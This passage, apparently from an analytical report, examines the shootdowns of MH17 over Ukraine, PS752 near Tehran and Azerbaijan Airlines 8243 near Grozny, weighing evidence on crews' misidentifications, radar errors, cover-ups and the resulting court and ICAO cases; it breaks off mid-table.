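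Aviation expert Michael Pietrucha, cited in the Kyiv Post's *Buk is powerful flawed weapon*, thought that even a fully trained crew working alone could not have identified a commercial airliner by its transponder signal. Experts in AP's *Without Radar, Missile May Not Have Identified Jet* (2014) agreed that a launcher crew needs the central radar to be certain what kind of aircraft it is shooting at. All of them spoke within days of the shootdown, and none had examined the launcher involved, so their statements are good evidence about this type of vehicle but do not prove how this one was equipped. A Mode III transponder code would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, but it could have given the crew a reason to ask someone.

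A launcher working alone also has more trouble finding targets. In the defense blog post *The Buk and MH17*, Corporal Frisk (2014) pointed out that running the radar burns fuel and gives off signals that Ukrainian aircraft could detect. He suggested that a spotter might have seen the target first and passed on a rough position. If the crew kept its radar off most of the time, it would have seen little of the normal traffic overhead. About 900 flights had crossed the Donetsk region in the previous seven days, an average of one every 11 minutes.

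### The launcher's day in Ukraine

On June 14 the separatists shot down an Il-76 military transport near Luhansk, killing 49 people, and Ukraine's forces began flying higher. The Joint Investigation Team found that this was one reason the separatists asked Moscow for longer-range air defenses. Igor Girkin, the DPR's defense minister, had already asked for "decent anti-aircraft systems with trained personnel".

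Attacks on Ukrainian aircraft continued in July. A missile brought down an An-26 transport at 6,500 meters on July 14, though American officials later said the evidence pointed to a launch from Russia. Two Su-25 attack jets were hit on July 16. The DPR suffered heavy losses that day in fighting near Snizhne, where it had too little defense against air strikes. The launcher crossed the border that night.

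| Local time | Event | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 17, about 09:15 | The launcher stands on a truck in Donetsk | Photo, phone data, witnesses |
| Shortly before 14:07 | It reaches a field near Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne | Intercepted calls, phone data, video |
| 16:19:31 | It fires one missile | Prosecutors' estimate |
| 16:20 | The missile hits MH17 | Flight recorders, radar |
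| 16:48 | A DPR commander reports shooting down a military jet | Intercepted call |
| 20:30 | Girkin orders the removal of a "damaged tank" | Intercepted call |
| July 18, 04:50 | The launcher passes through Luhansk with a missile missing | Video |
| About 06:00 | It crosses back into Russia | Joint Investigation Team |

The airliner was about 34 kilometers northwest of the launcher when the crew fired, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2021). The missile took about 32 seconds to reach it. A Buk missile homes in on the launcher's radar signal reflected off the target, so in principle the crew could have broken off the attack during those seconds by switching off the radar beam.

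Two witnesses near the field described the launch. One of them, known as X48, also noticed four soldiers in helmets with "ears", which resemble the headsets TELAR crews wear. A resident of Torez photographed the smoke trail about five minutes after the impact. Satellite images from July 20 show a burned corner and wide vehicle tracks in the field that were not there on July 16.

To trace the launcher, investigators compared it with 2,481 images of TELARs, mostly from Ukraine and Russia. The Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020) describes 15 features, including an odd road wheel, that together matched only one vehicle. It belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade and had traveled toward the Ukrainian border in a military convoy in June. Prosecutors identified a van and a jeep escorting it in the footage from July 17, but no Buk radar or command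 vehicle.

### The first claims of a military kill

The DPR's supporters initially celebrated. At 16:34 the Russian channel LifeNews reported that rebels had shot down an An-26, and a separatist social media page made the same claim three minutes later. A DPR press officer phoned the photographer Jérôme Sessini to say they had shot down a Ukrainian military plane. Sessini learned on the way to the crash site that it was a Malaysian airliner, he recalled in an interview quoted in the Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020).

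In an intercepted call at 16:48, Leonid Kharchenko, whose men were guarding the launcher, told his superior, Sergei Dubinskiy, that they had already shot down a "Sushka", a nickname for a Sukhoi combat aircraft. Dubinskiy praised them. In another intercepted call at 17:42, Dubinskiy was still telling another fighter about it and thanking God that the Buk had arrived that morning.

By 18:44, as news of the airliner spread, the story had changed. In the new version, a Ukrainian Sukhoi had shot down the airliner, and the Buk had then shot down the Sukhoi. Dubinskiy had trouble following it and asked several times whether it was true. When he passed it on to Girkin as good news, Girkin replied that he did not believe much of it.

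These conversations are good evidence that the fighters thought they had hit a military aircraft, because they were boasting before they had any reason to make excuses. They are weaker evidence of what the crew thought, because nobody on the recorded calls is known to have been inside the launcher. The speakers also named different types of aircraft, although an An-26, a slow propeller transport, looks nothing like a Sukhoi jet. They may have been naming the kinds of aircraft that had been shot down in the area that week.

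The witness M58, a DPR fighter at the nearby checkpoint, said that everyone, including the commanders, told him they had hit a military transport, and they were happy. Some of them drove to the crash site and came back about an hour later looking somber. One told him there were children's toys lying around. According to the Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), M58 was inconsistent about times and distances, but the judges believed him about the launch and the change from joy to horror. He too was repeating what others had told him about the target.

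### What the crew may have believed

Almost everyone who has studied the evidence thinks the crew mistook MH17 for a military aircraft. This is an inference, but a strong one. The separatists had asked for the weapon to use against Ukrainian aircraft, they had come under air attack the day before, and the men around the launcher reacted as if the launch had succeeded.

The crew was not aiming at another aircraft nearby. Interfax-Ukraine's *No military aircraft flying above eastern Ukraine at same time as MH17* quotes the Dutch Safety Board's finding that radar showed three other airliners in the area, the nearest 33 kilometers from MH17, and no military aircraft.

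The launcher had to measure its target's position and speed to aim the missile, and those measurements should have raised doubts about some possible identifications. MH17 was flying at about 900 kilometers an hour at an altitude of 10 kilometers. An An-26 cruises at roughly half that speed and cannot climb that high. An Il-76 can fly at airliner heights, however, and Ukraine had been flying them. A crew expecting a large transport might therefore have found nothing odd about the track, although it should have been much more suspicious if it knew how many airliners flew at that height.

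One intercepted call seemed at first to link a report of an approaching aircraft to the launch. At 16:18:07, a man with the call sign Nayomnik told the DPR commander Igor Bezler that a "bird" was flying toward him, too high to see behind the clouds. Bezler told him to report it up the chain of command. The call ended at 16:18:44, only 47 seconds before the estimated launch.

The Public Prosecution Service doubted that this call caused the shootdown. MH17 had already flown 30 kilometers past the phone mast Nayomnik was using, and a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was also nearby, so he may have meant a different aircraft. Investigators found no sign that anyone passed the message to the crew. According to a Ukrainian training manual, a TELAR needs at least 2 minutes and 30 seconds to go from its second level of readiness to its first. To fire at 16:19:31, the crew would have had to begin by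 16:17:01, more than a minute before the call started. The message could have mattered only if the launcher was already fully ready, a state in which enemy sensors can detect it.

The early preparation suggests that something else had alerted the crew, or that it was already watching the sky. Someone could have reported a military aircraft, and the crew could then have mistaken the next large radar track for it. The crew could also have found MH17 itself and assumed that anything flying high over the front was Ukrainian. Or it may never have seriously considered whether the aircraft was civilian. Scenario fulfillment would fit the first two possibilities, but nobody outside the crew knows what data it had or whether it misread them.

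It is also unclear how rushed the crew was. If the launcher's radar first detected MH17 at 80 kilometers, for example, and the aircraft was flying at 900 kilometers an hour, the crew had about three minutes before firing at 34 kilometers. The operators might have wanted to switch the radar off quickly, but there is no evidence that they believed, as the *Vincennes* crew did, that the aircraft was about to attack them. They may have been looking for aircraft to shoot down rather than defending themselves. If so, lack of information explains the error better than fear does.

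In August 2014, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, proposed that the crew hit MH17 by mistake while trying to shoot down an Aeroflot airliner so that Russia could blame Ukraine. The court's conclusion that the crew believed its target was military contradicts that theory.

### Russia's competing accounts

Russia denies that any Russian Buk was in eastern Ukraine. At a press conference on July 21, 2014, its defense ministry mentioned a Ukrainian fighter near MH17 and a Ukrainian Buk launcher near the village of Zaroshchenske. Russian officials focused on the fighter at first, then switched to the launcher after the Dutch Safety Board provisionally concluded in 2015 that a Buk missile had hit the plane.

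Very little evidence still supports the theory that a fighter shot down MH17. Neither Russian nor Ukrainian primary radar data show a military aircraft near MH17, and nobody has found the wreckage of a second aircraft, according to the Public Prosecution Service. A fragment from the captain's body had the bow-tie shape found only in the 9N314M warhead and carried melted glass from the cockpit window. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, objected that this fragment was too light. It weighed 5.7 grams, compared with 8.1 grams for an intact one, but some fragments recovered from a test explosion weighed only 2.5 grams.

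Almaz-Antey's calculations placed the launch near Zaroshchenske. The Hague District Court gave them no weight because the company had not explained its methods well enough for independent experts to check them. The independent calculations did not pinpoint the launch site. A Dutch aerospace center calculated an area of 75 square kilometers that included the field, but Belgium's military academy calculated an area that left the spot X48 pointed out just outside it. The case for the field depends much more on the calls, photographs, phone data and witnesses, which come from different sources and agree, than on these calculations.

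The defense for Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant to take part in the trial through lawyers, raised another possibility, that a Ukrainian launcher had aimed at an Air India aircraft coming from the east and hit MH17 by accident. This would have been a guidance failure, like the one that destroyed Siberia Airlines 1812, rather than a mistaken identification.

The judges rejected it on technical grounds. The Air India aircraft was far out of range. The launcher's radar would have been pointing east while MH17 approached from the northwest, so the missile would have had no echo from MH17 to follow. The missile would also have needed to make a U-turn.

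In 2018 Russia's defense ministry claimed that the videos of the launcher were fakes, partly because lines that should have been parallel did not meet at one point. The Netherlands Forensic Institute replied that the method works only on lines known to be parallel, and that a moving phone or dashboard camera distorts them anyway. It found no sign of manipulation. The ministry's claim also contradicted its position in 2014, when it accepted the Luhansk video as genuine and said that it showed a town under Ukrainian control, citing a billboard address that does not appear in the video.

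### Why the mistake was no defense

The Hague District Court tried four men in their absence for bringing down the aircraft and murdering the people aboard. In November 2022, in a judgment nobody appealed, it convicted Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko and sentenced them to life in prison. It acquitted Pulatov, who knew about the launcher but had not contributed to its use and could not have countermanded Dubinskiy's order.

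The judges accepted that the crew mistook the aircraft for a military one, but held that the launch was still intentional and premeditated. A Buk crew has to choose a position, prepare the system, select a target and decide to fire, so it does not launch by accident or on impulse. It also knows that a hit will kill everyone aboard.

The court had to decide whether the defendants had combatant immunity, the rule that protects soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts of war, such as attacking an enemy military aircraft. It found that Russia had exercised overall control of the DPR since mid-May 2014, which made the war international. But immunity belongs only to members of a state's armed forces. Russia had never accepted the DPR's fighters as part of its forces, and the defendants had also denied that they were.

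Without combatant immunity, they had no more right than any other civilian to shoot down a military aircraft. Killing the crew of an An-26 would also have been murder, so mistaking MH17 for a military aircraft did not change the kind of crime they committed.

The court used Russia's control to classify the war and Russia's denial to deny the fighters immunity. These findings are compatible because control concerns what was happening on the ground, while immunity depends on a state taking responsibility for the people who fight for it. The court considered the mistake relevant to the degree of blame, but not enough to justify a shorter sentence.

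The judges established more about who supplied and guarded the weapon than about the identification error. They described how a crew should check a target and abandon an attack on a civil aircraft, but could not establish whether this crew checked anything, who ordered the launch, or why. They found no proof that Girkin knew of the launcher before it fired, but convicted him because he had authority over such weapons and accepted their use.

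The mistake could matter much more for the crew. The Joint Investigation Team said that its members, as regular Russian soldiers, might be able to claim immunity unless they had committed a war crime. To decide whether they had, investigators would need to know how they came to fire. The investigators had three possible names from second-hand information but could not confirm them. They suspended the inquiry in February 2023 after exhausting their leads outside Russia.

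### The rulings of 2025

Two international bodies then considered whether Russia was responsible as a state, which they could do without identifying the crew. In May 2025 ICAO's council upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken the international rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The council had not found such a breach when it ruled on Iran Air 655 in 1989. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

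In July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia was responsible for the deaths. The court thought it most likely that whoever fired had aimed at MH17, mistakenly believing it was a military aircraft. It did not need to decide whether that person was a Russian soldier or a separatist, because it held Russia responsible for both. It also found that Russia had not taken measures to ensure that those using the weapon could identify military targets accurately. On that view, the fault began when someone sent the launcher to operate under busy airspace without a reliable way to recognize an airliner.

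## PS752 and a misaligned radar near Tehran, 2020

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) had stationed a missile launcher under the flight paths of Tehran's main international airport. On January 8, 2020, its operator fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines PS752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died. Iran says the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, partly because his radar was misaligned and showed the plane coming from the wrong direction.

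Unlike the MH17 investigators, Iran had the launcher and its crew, but it has published little about either. It issued a short factual report by its Civil Aviation Organization, *PS752 Accident Investigation*, in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. The most thorough check on both reports is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which quotes the final report at length. The Canadian team used public evidence and classified intelligence, but only Iran had full access to the crash site, the witnesses and the people responsible.

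### The morning of January 8

On January 3, a US drone strike near Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, commander of the IRGC's Quds Force. Iran retaliated at about 02:00 Tehran time on January 8 by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases used by US forces, and expected the Americans to hit back. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, head of the IRGC's aerospace force, later said that his units were at the highest level of alert and that the air defense network had warned them several times of incoming cruise missiles. No American attack came, so those warnings were presumably false alarms.

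The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with two radars, its own missiles and a crew of three or four. It can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometers away and up to 6 kilometers high. According to the defense publisher Janes, it can intercept cruise missiles as well as aircraft. The launcher reached its position near Bidganeh, west of Tehran, at about midnight.

Iran left the airspace over Tehran open and gave airlines no official warning. Its only precaution for flights leaving the airport was to require military approval, from about 04:00, before each aircraft started its engines. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization says this was meant to help the defense network identify civil flights correctly.

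The times below come mainly from Iran's final report. The factual report's times are up to three seconds later, which is within its stated margin of error.

| Tehran time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher 100 meters, according to Iran |
| 05:00 to 05:39 | Four airliners take off safely |
| 05:55 | PS752 receives clearance to start its engines, after military approval |
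| 06:07 | The crew switches the launcher from standby to operation, according to Iran |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to a coordination center, according to Iran |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit voice recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

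By these figures, the operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the airliner and 20 seconds after trying to report it. Hajizadeh told reporters that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the sequence, but the published times don't explain a ten-second limit. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour needs 48 seconds to cover 12 kilometers. The operator had little time, but perhaps more than Hajizadeh suggested.

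The first missile took about 17 seconds to reach the aircraft. A Tor-M1 steers its missiles by radio all the way to the target, and experts told the Canadian team that the operator could probably have prevented a hit by cutting off the guidance.

Instead, he fired again, 13 seconds after the first detonation. According to Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, he had seen the target continue on its path. The damaged airliner would have looked to him like a missile he had failed to stop. The launcher then displayed a message that the second shot had failed too, but video suggests that this missile also exploded. How much damage it did is unknown.

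### How the error moved the airliner

A radar measures the direction of a target relative to the vehicle it is mounted on. The system needs the vehicle's heading to convert that into a compass direction. According to Iran, the crew failed to realign the system with north after moving the launcher. Every direction on the display was then 107 degrees too large, or 105 degrees according to the final report.

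Compass directions run clockwise from north, so east is 90 degrees, south 180 and west 270. When the operator detected PS752, its azimuth (its direction as seen from the launcher) was 143 degrees, roughly southeast. Its course, the direction in which it was flying, was 309 degrees, roughly northwest. The display added 107 to both:

Displayed azimuth: 143 + 107 = 250 degrees

Displayed course: 309 + 107 = 416, and 416 − 360 = 56 degrees

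An airliner climbing away from the airport to the southeast therefore appeared in the west-southwest, flying northeast toward Tehran. Iran expected an attack from Iraq to come from roughly that direction.

The factual report gives the false course as 52 degrees, which does not fit its other numbers. Jeremy Binnie pointed out in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the report's map shows 56 degrees. With the final report's 105-degree error, the azimuth would be 248 degrees and the course 54. On any of these figures, the operator would have seen a target approaching the capital from the southwest.

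PS752 really was approaching the launcher, so the misalignment did not create that appearance. The error rotated the whole picture on the display without changing distances or the angles between directions. From the aircraft's actual position, at 143 degrees from the launcher, a direct approach would have been on a course of 143 + 180 = 323 degrees. PS752 was on 309, only 14 degrees off. The display showed it at 250 degrees on a course of 56, also 14 degrees off the direct course of 70. If the airliner was 15 kilometers away, for example, it would have passed about 15 × sin 14° ≈ 3.6 kilometers from the launcher.

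The misaligned radar made the aircraft appear to be coming from the direction of Iraq instead of from the airport. This removed the obvious innocent explanation for an unknown aircraft that night, that it had just taken off.

The same rotation could have misdirected the crew's attention. Air defense crews often have an assigned sector to watch. If this crew had orders to watch from 230 to 270 degrees, toward Iraq, the 107-degree error meant they were actually watching from 123 to 163 degrees, which includes the point where the radar detected PS752. Experts the Canadian team consulted thought the operator might have fixated on targets in such a sector and neglected signs that one of them was an airliner.

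### What could still have exposed the mistake

A misaligned radar still measures speed and altitude correctly. Two minutes after takeoff, an airliner is climbing and flying well below cruising speed. A cruise missile normally flies faster, and it stays low or descends as it nears its target. But an airliner climbing at a typical 2,000 feet a minute gains only about 1,400 feet in 43 seconds. The Canadian team did not know how precisely this model of Tor-M1 displayed altitude, so it could not say how obvious the climb would have been.

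The size of the aircraft might not have been obvious either, because the main screens of such systems typically show the same icon for any unidentified object. The Tor-M1 also has a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Other lights near the horizon can make them hard to pick out, though, and Iran has not said whether the operator used the camera.

PS752's transponder was working, and air traffic controllers received its signals until the first missile exploded. But the launcher may not have been able to read them. Russian IFF sets are known to send queries in a different radio band from the one airliners' transponders use. If this launcher had such a set, an airliner's transponder would never reply to it, and the lack of a reply would not be evidence of an attack. The Canadian team could not establish whether the launcher had an IFF set or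 whether it was switched on.

Some countries with older missile systems mark civil air routes on the radar display by hand. This normally sensible precaution could have made matters worse on the misaligned radar. If the crew had drawn the route in its true compass position, PS752 would have appeared 107 degrees away from it, far from any normal airline route.

The military had approved PS752's departure 19 minutes before the launcher's operator detected it. Iran says that a coordination center run by the military also received civil radar data on the flight, so people elsewhere in the defense network should have known what the aircraft was. The Canadian team found no evidence showing whether any of this information reached the launcher or its immediate headquarters.

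### The flights that left safely

Nine airliners had left the airport earlier that night, four of them after the launcher's reported move at 04:54. Their flight paths were similar to PS752's, so on a misaligned display they too would have seemed to come from the southwest.

The Canadian team considers this the clearest sign of a failure of command. Iran's own procedure required the operator to consult his superiors to distinguish an airliner from an attacker. He would probably have reported some of those earlier flights, and his superiors should have noticed that his directions were badly wrong. Comparing his direction for a single aircraft with theirs would have been enough to find the error, and software could make that comparison too. If headquarters had an aircraft at 143 degrees from the launcher and the operator reported one at 250 degrees, at the same distance and time, the difference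 was the error.

Iran says the launcher was on standby until 06:07. If its radars were off until then, the crew would have seen none of the four departures and had much less chance to discover the misalignment. The Canadian team found it hard to believe that a crew on the highest level of alert would leave its launcher inactive for more than an hour. It also doubted that moving the launcher 100 meters could have caused the misalignment, because such a short move does not typically require realignment. The launcher might instead have been misaligned since around midnight if it had arrived on a trailer with its power off.

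These are good reasons to doubt Iran's story, but they don't prove the Canadian version. The "missed opportunities" in it are inferred from how the procedure should have worked, because no record of any earlier exchange between the operator and his superiors has become public.

The Canadian version also raises the question of why the operator fired on this airliner if he had been tracking others from the same false direction since 05:00. Perhaps his superiors had identified the earlier flights for him, and this time he could not reach them. But he would then have had reason to expect airliners from that direction, which would make his decision to fire harder to excuse. The launcher's recordings might answer this question, but Iran has not shared them.

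### What Iran documented and what it only asserted

The factual report says its investigators had access to all the people and records they needed. Eight months later, the final report placed the military's actions outside its scope and left the armed forces to investigate them. Together, the reports give precise times and angles but don't explain how the crew made its decisions.

| Iran's account | Outside evidence |
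| --- | --- |
| The launcher fired two missiles about 30 seconds apart | Security camera video shows both launches |
| PS752 was on a normal path | The Canadian team agreed |
| The radar was misaligned by 105 or 107 degrees | The system's specifications are consistent with this, but no recording is public |
| The misalignment followed a 100-meter move at 04:54 | None |
| The launcher was on standby until 06:07 | None |
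| The operator tried to report the target | None |
| He fired without permission | Nothing contradicts this |

The attempted report is especially hard to assess. Iran says the coordination center's recordings contain no such message, which is to be expected whether the network failed or the operator never called.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization describes the shootdown as a chain of four failures: the radar's misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the launch without an order. It says the aircraft would not have been shot down if any one of them had not happened. News coverage concentrated on the misalignment. The German broadcaster DW quoted a statement that it "initiated a hazard chain".

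The last failure, firing without an order, matters at least as much. According to the factual report, an operator who could not reach the coordination center and had received no order was not allowed to fire. If the operator had followed that rule, he would not have fired at PS752, however wrong his display was.

The rule to hold fire if communications fail is hard to obey when an attack seems imminent. Air defense launchers are often an attacker's first targets, and a crew that holds fire might let a real cruise missile through. A commander who relies on this rule therefore needs communications that still work when many crews are calling at once.

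Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had cut the operator off. Tehran's military prosecutor said there was no solid evidence of a cyberattack or of disruption to the defense network. The Canadian team found no sign of jamming and thought overload more likely. It also pointed out that an outage should have affected other launchers, and Iran has not said whether it did.

### One operator or a failure of command

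Iran's final report blamed the operator's mistakes. The Canadian team agreed that he had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target and fired without permission, but concluded that a working command system would have prevented the launch. It said his immediate superiors should have found the misalignment. It also said more senior officials had put missile crews on high alert beside an open airport after a "severely flawed" assessment that the risk of misidentification was low.

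The Canadian explanation is better because it covers conditions that would have endangered other flights even with a different operator. Blaming everything on one man would also be odd when the vehicle had a crew of three or four. Iran's final report does not explain what the others were doing or why nobody stopped him. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that he may have trained others on the Tor-M1, in which case inexperience would not explain much.

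It is also unclear how closely anyone was supervising the launcher. Military experts told the Canadian team that such launchers typically work in a group with a command post, but Iran has not said whether this one did. Janes reported that 2019 satellite imagery indicated another Iranian Tor-M1 operating alone. If the Bidganeh crew was also alone, it was in much the same position as the crew that shot down MH17.

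Scenario fulfillment could explain why the operator overlooked the plane's climb, if his display showed it. But Iran has published no testimony from him about what he saw, so this is only a guess.

### The dispute over intent

In its *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), filed at the International Court of Justice, Iran maintains that its forces hit the aircraft "unintentionally and due to human error". This position is awkward for Iran because, in its case over Iran Air 655, it had argued that nobody could have misread displays as simple as those on the *Vincennes*.

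The families' association does not accept Iran's explanation that human error caused the shootdown. Its chronology, PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, calls the shootdown an attack and says that no transparent, independent investigation has supported Iran's claim. In September 2022, the association asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court to examine whether individuals were criminally responsible. The prosecutor has not announced an investigation.

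Iran's behavior after the crash gave the families good reason to distrust it. Hajizadeh later admitted that he had known that morning that a missile had hit something, and had told the authorities it might well be an Iranian mistake. According to the *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023), which Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom filed at the International Court of Justice, the armed forces then isolated the people who knew and forbade them to talk. Officials denied for three days that a missile was involved. By the time Iran admitted it, bulldozers had cleared the main crash site.

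The joint application also says the IRGC's commander told relatives that the victims were "martyrs" whose deaths had helped avoid a war with the United States. A suspicious listener could take that as a motive for shooting the plane down, but it could equally have been a clumsy attempt to give the deaths meaning.

None of this is strong evidence that anyone planned to destroy an airliner. Officials would have had reason to hide either a deliberate attack or a humiliating accident, so the cover-up is about equally likely in both cases. The cover-up is much better evidence that Iran's unsupported statements deserve little trust.

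The Canadian team looked into several specific suspicions, including that someone had removed passengers before takeoff. It found that two people with tickets had not boarded, for reasons unrelated to the shootdown. The flight was late because the crew had to unload baggage to reduce the plane's weight. The team also considered a recording, reported by CBC News, in which a man identified as Iran's foreign minister called the shootdown accidental but later mentioned a "thousand possibilities", including a deliberate act by infiltrators. The team took those remarks as hypothetical. It found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the shootdown.

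An Ontario court had reached a different conclusion in May 2021, a month before that report appeared. Ruling in a lawsuit by several victims' families, it found that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism under Canadian law. In January 2022 it awarded them C$107 million plus interest and costs. But this was a default judgment, because Iran took no part, and nobody challenged the families' evidence. The ruling has legal force in Canada, but the forensic report is the better guide to what the operator believed, because its investigators could compare Iran's claims with classified intelligence.

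Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intentional". As with MH17, the operator could have launched the missile deliberately without knowing that his target was an airliner, and the evidence suggests he did not know. His commanders could also have been reckless without wanting an airliner destroyed, if they knew the danger and left passengers exposed to it.

In his message at the front of the Canadian forensic report, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau blames Iran's "recklessness, incompetence, and wanton disregard for human life". Journalists and officials often attribute a finding of recklessness to the report itself, but the forensic team drew no legal conclusions. Its findings do give Trudeau's charge some support. Iran knew from Iran Air 655 and MH17 what can happen when airliners fly within range of missile crews, and its own military had assessed the risk of misidentification that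 night. The charge fits the planners better than the missile operator.

### The Iranian trial

Iran first said it had charged six people. Its military prosecutor later announced indictments against ten, but did not disclose their identities or the evidence against them.

In April 2023, a military court announced convictions of several lower-ranking personnel, according to PS752 Justice. The families and the four governments rejected the trial as a sham, objecting that it was neither independent nor transparent and did not hold senior officials to account. The verdicts matched Iran's earlier account, which placed the fault with the people nearest the launch. A public trial could have tested that account by questioning the crew and its superiors about the message, the standby period and the earlier flights.

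### The international cases

The four governments have brought two cases against Iran, and both were still stuck on preliminary questions in late 2026.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom filed their first case against Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023, after failing to agree with Iran on arbitration. They sued under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation. They argue that Iran did not take all practicable measures to prevent an unlawful and intentional offense, and that it then failed to investigate and prosecute fairly. Because the treaty concerns intentional acts, Iran's claim of human error could matter a great deal. The court would have to decide whether deliberately firing at a misidentified target counts as an intentional offense under the treaty.

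In January 2025, Iran challenged the court's jurisdiction and the admissibility of the case, which suspended the proceedings on the merits. *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2025) set a deadline for the four states' written answer, which they filed that May.

In the second case, which they brought before ICAO's council in January 2024, the four states accuse Iran of breaking the same Chicago Convention rule that the council later found Russia had broken over MH17. Iran objected that the four states had never negotiated in good faith and that Britain had not proved that any of its nationals were aboard. In March 2025 the council rejected both objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. The vote settled only whether the council could hear the case, not whether Iran had broken the rule.

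Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the next month, and the appeal paused the ICAO case. Iran's procedural complaints are that the council treated two separate objections as one, voted without deliberating, and then changed its written reasons for letting Britain take part. On negotiations, Iran had some support from Brazil's representative, who dissented and argued that requiring a state to admit responsibility before talks begin does not seem compatible with genuine negotiation.

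The four states answered the appeal on March 27, 2026, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026) reported. Neither the court nor the council has ruled on whether Iran broke international law.

The families have had more success in changing how countries investigate such cases. Iran's accident investigators belonged to the civil aviation authority, under the same ministry that oversees the airports, and they left the military's actions out of their final report. PS752 Justice reports that, after the association campaigned for six years, ICAO's council adopted new rules on conflicts of interest in accident investigations. The rules take effect in November 2028.

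## Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 and mistaken targets in the drone wars, 2024 to 2026

On December 25, 2024, a Russian air defense missile exploded beside Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, whose crew had just given up trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia. The plane, an Embraer 190, stayed in the air for another 74 minutes, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people aboard, 38 died. As with PS752 in Tehran in 2020, the airport had stayed open while missile crews nearby were on alert. No attack came in Tehran, but Russian officials say Ukrainian drones were attacking Grozny that morning.

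Investigators recovered both flight recorders, so events aboard the airliner are fairly clear. The main source for what happened at the launcher is an unverified leaked statement.

### Two attempts to land

Most details of the flight come from a February 2025 preliminary report by Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport, *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*. At 07:26 Grozny time, half an hour after leaving Baku, the crew told controllers they had lost both GPS receivers. A notice to pilots had warned that satellite navigation might fail around Grozny. The airport had withdrawn the instrument landing system for the runway in use, so the crew had to follow an older procedure based on a radio beacon and ask the controller for headings.

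The usual explanation for the lost GPS is jamming, which Russia uses against drones that steer by satellite. The aircraft may also have received false signals. At 07:37 the flight data recorder's clock jumped ahead by 4 minutes and 32 seconds. A receiver that gets no signal normally keeps its own time, so a sudden jump suggests a false signal. Moments before the jump, an automatic terrain warning to pull up had sounded, although the pilots had just reported reaching about 13,000 feet. The preliminary report doesn't explain either event.

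The crew abandoned its first approach at 07:53 because the plane was not stable on its path. The controller then told the pilots to expect a satellite-based approach, and they had to repeat that they had no GPS. At 08:02 he said he could not see them on his display. They abandoned the second approach at 08:11, under low cloud, and asked to return to Baku.

The plane was climbing and turning north when the cockpit voice recorder picked up a bang at 08:13:31 and another at 08:13:56. One of the plane's three hydraulic systems lost all pressure within about three seconds of the first bang, and the other two had failed by 08:13:54, before the second bang. The first explosion therefore did the decisive damage. Azernews' summary, *Azerbaijan releases preliminary report on Embraer 190 crash near Aktau*, gives slightly different intervals but the same order.

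The pilots thought they had hit birds. A flight attendant told the captain that two seats had exploded. The control surfaces no longer responded, so the pilots steered by varying engine thrust. Azerbaijani officials later said that Russia had refused to let the plane land. In the published extracts of the radio traffic, however, a controller offers Makhachkala, and the crew asks about its weather and chooses Baku, then Aktau. The extracts are incomplete, so Russia may have refused at some other point. The plane hit the ground about 5 kilometers from Aktau's runway, and 29 people survived.

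A year later the ministry issued an interim statement, *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия* (2025). Its specialists had found no sign that the plane's oxygen cylinders exploded, another early theory. They said warhead fragments had presumably caused the damage, but they could not establish the type of warhead. Azerbaijani officials had identified the weapon as a Pantsir-S1, a Russian short-range system that carries guns and missiles on one vehicle.

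Kazakhstan's investigators can establish what hit the plane, but they are unlikely to explain why anyone fired, because their purpose is to prevent accidents. The preliminary report leaves questions of blame to a separate criminal case.

### The leaked statement

On July 1, 2025, the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika published audio recordings and a handwritten note that it had received anonymously. The note carried the signature of a captain who commanded a Pantsir near Grozny. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian officer admits to downing Azerbaijani airliner in reported leak*, he wrote that his only reliable link to his superiors was a mobile phone. His radar detected a target at 08:11, and he received the order to destroy it by phone.

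The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, judged the note most likely authentic. It obtained a recording of a call in which the captain confirmed writing an explanation for the army commander after the strike. The recording is good evidence for the note's authenticity, but it comes from journalists, and the rest of the leaked material is harder to check.

The table combines the leaked times with those from the Kazakh report.

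| Grozny time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:09 to 08:13 | The air defense division's radars are not tracking the airliner | Leak |
| 08:11 | The Pantsir's radar detects a target | Leak |
| 08:11:42 | The airliner's crew says it is returning to Baku | Radio transcript |
| 08:12 | The captain reports a possible drone | Leak |
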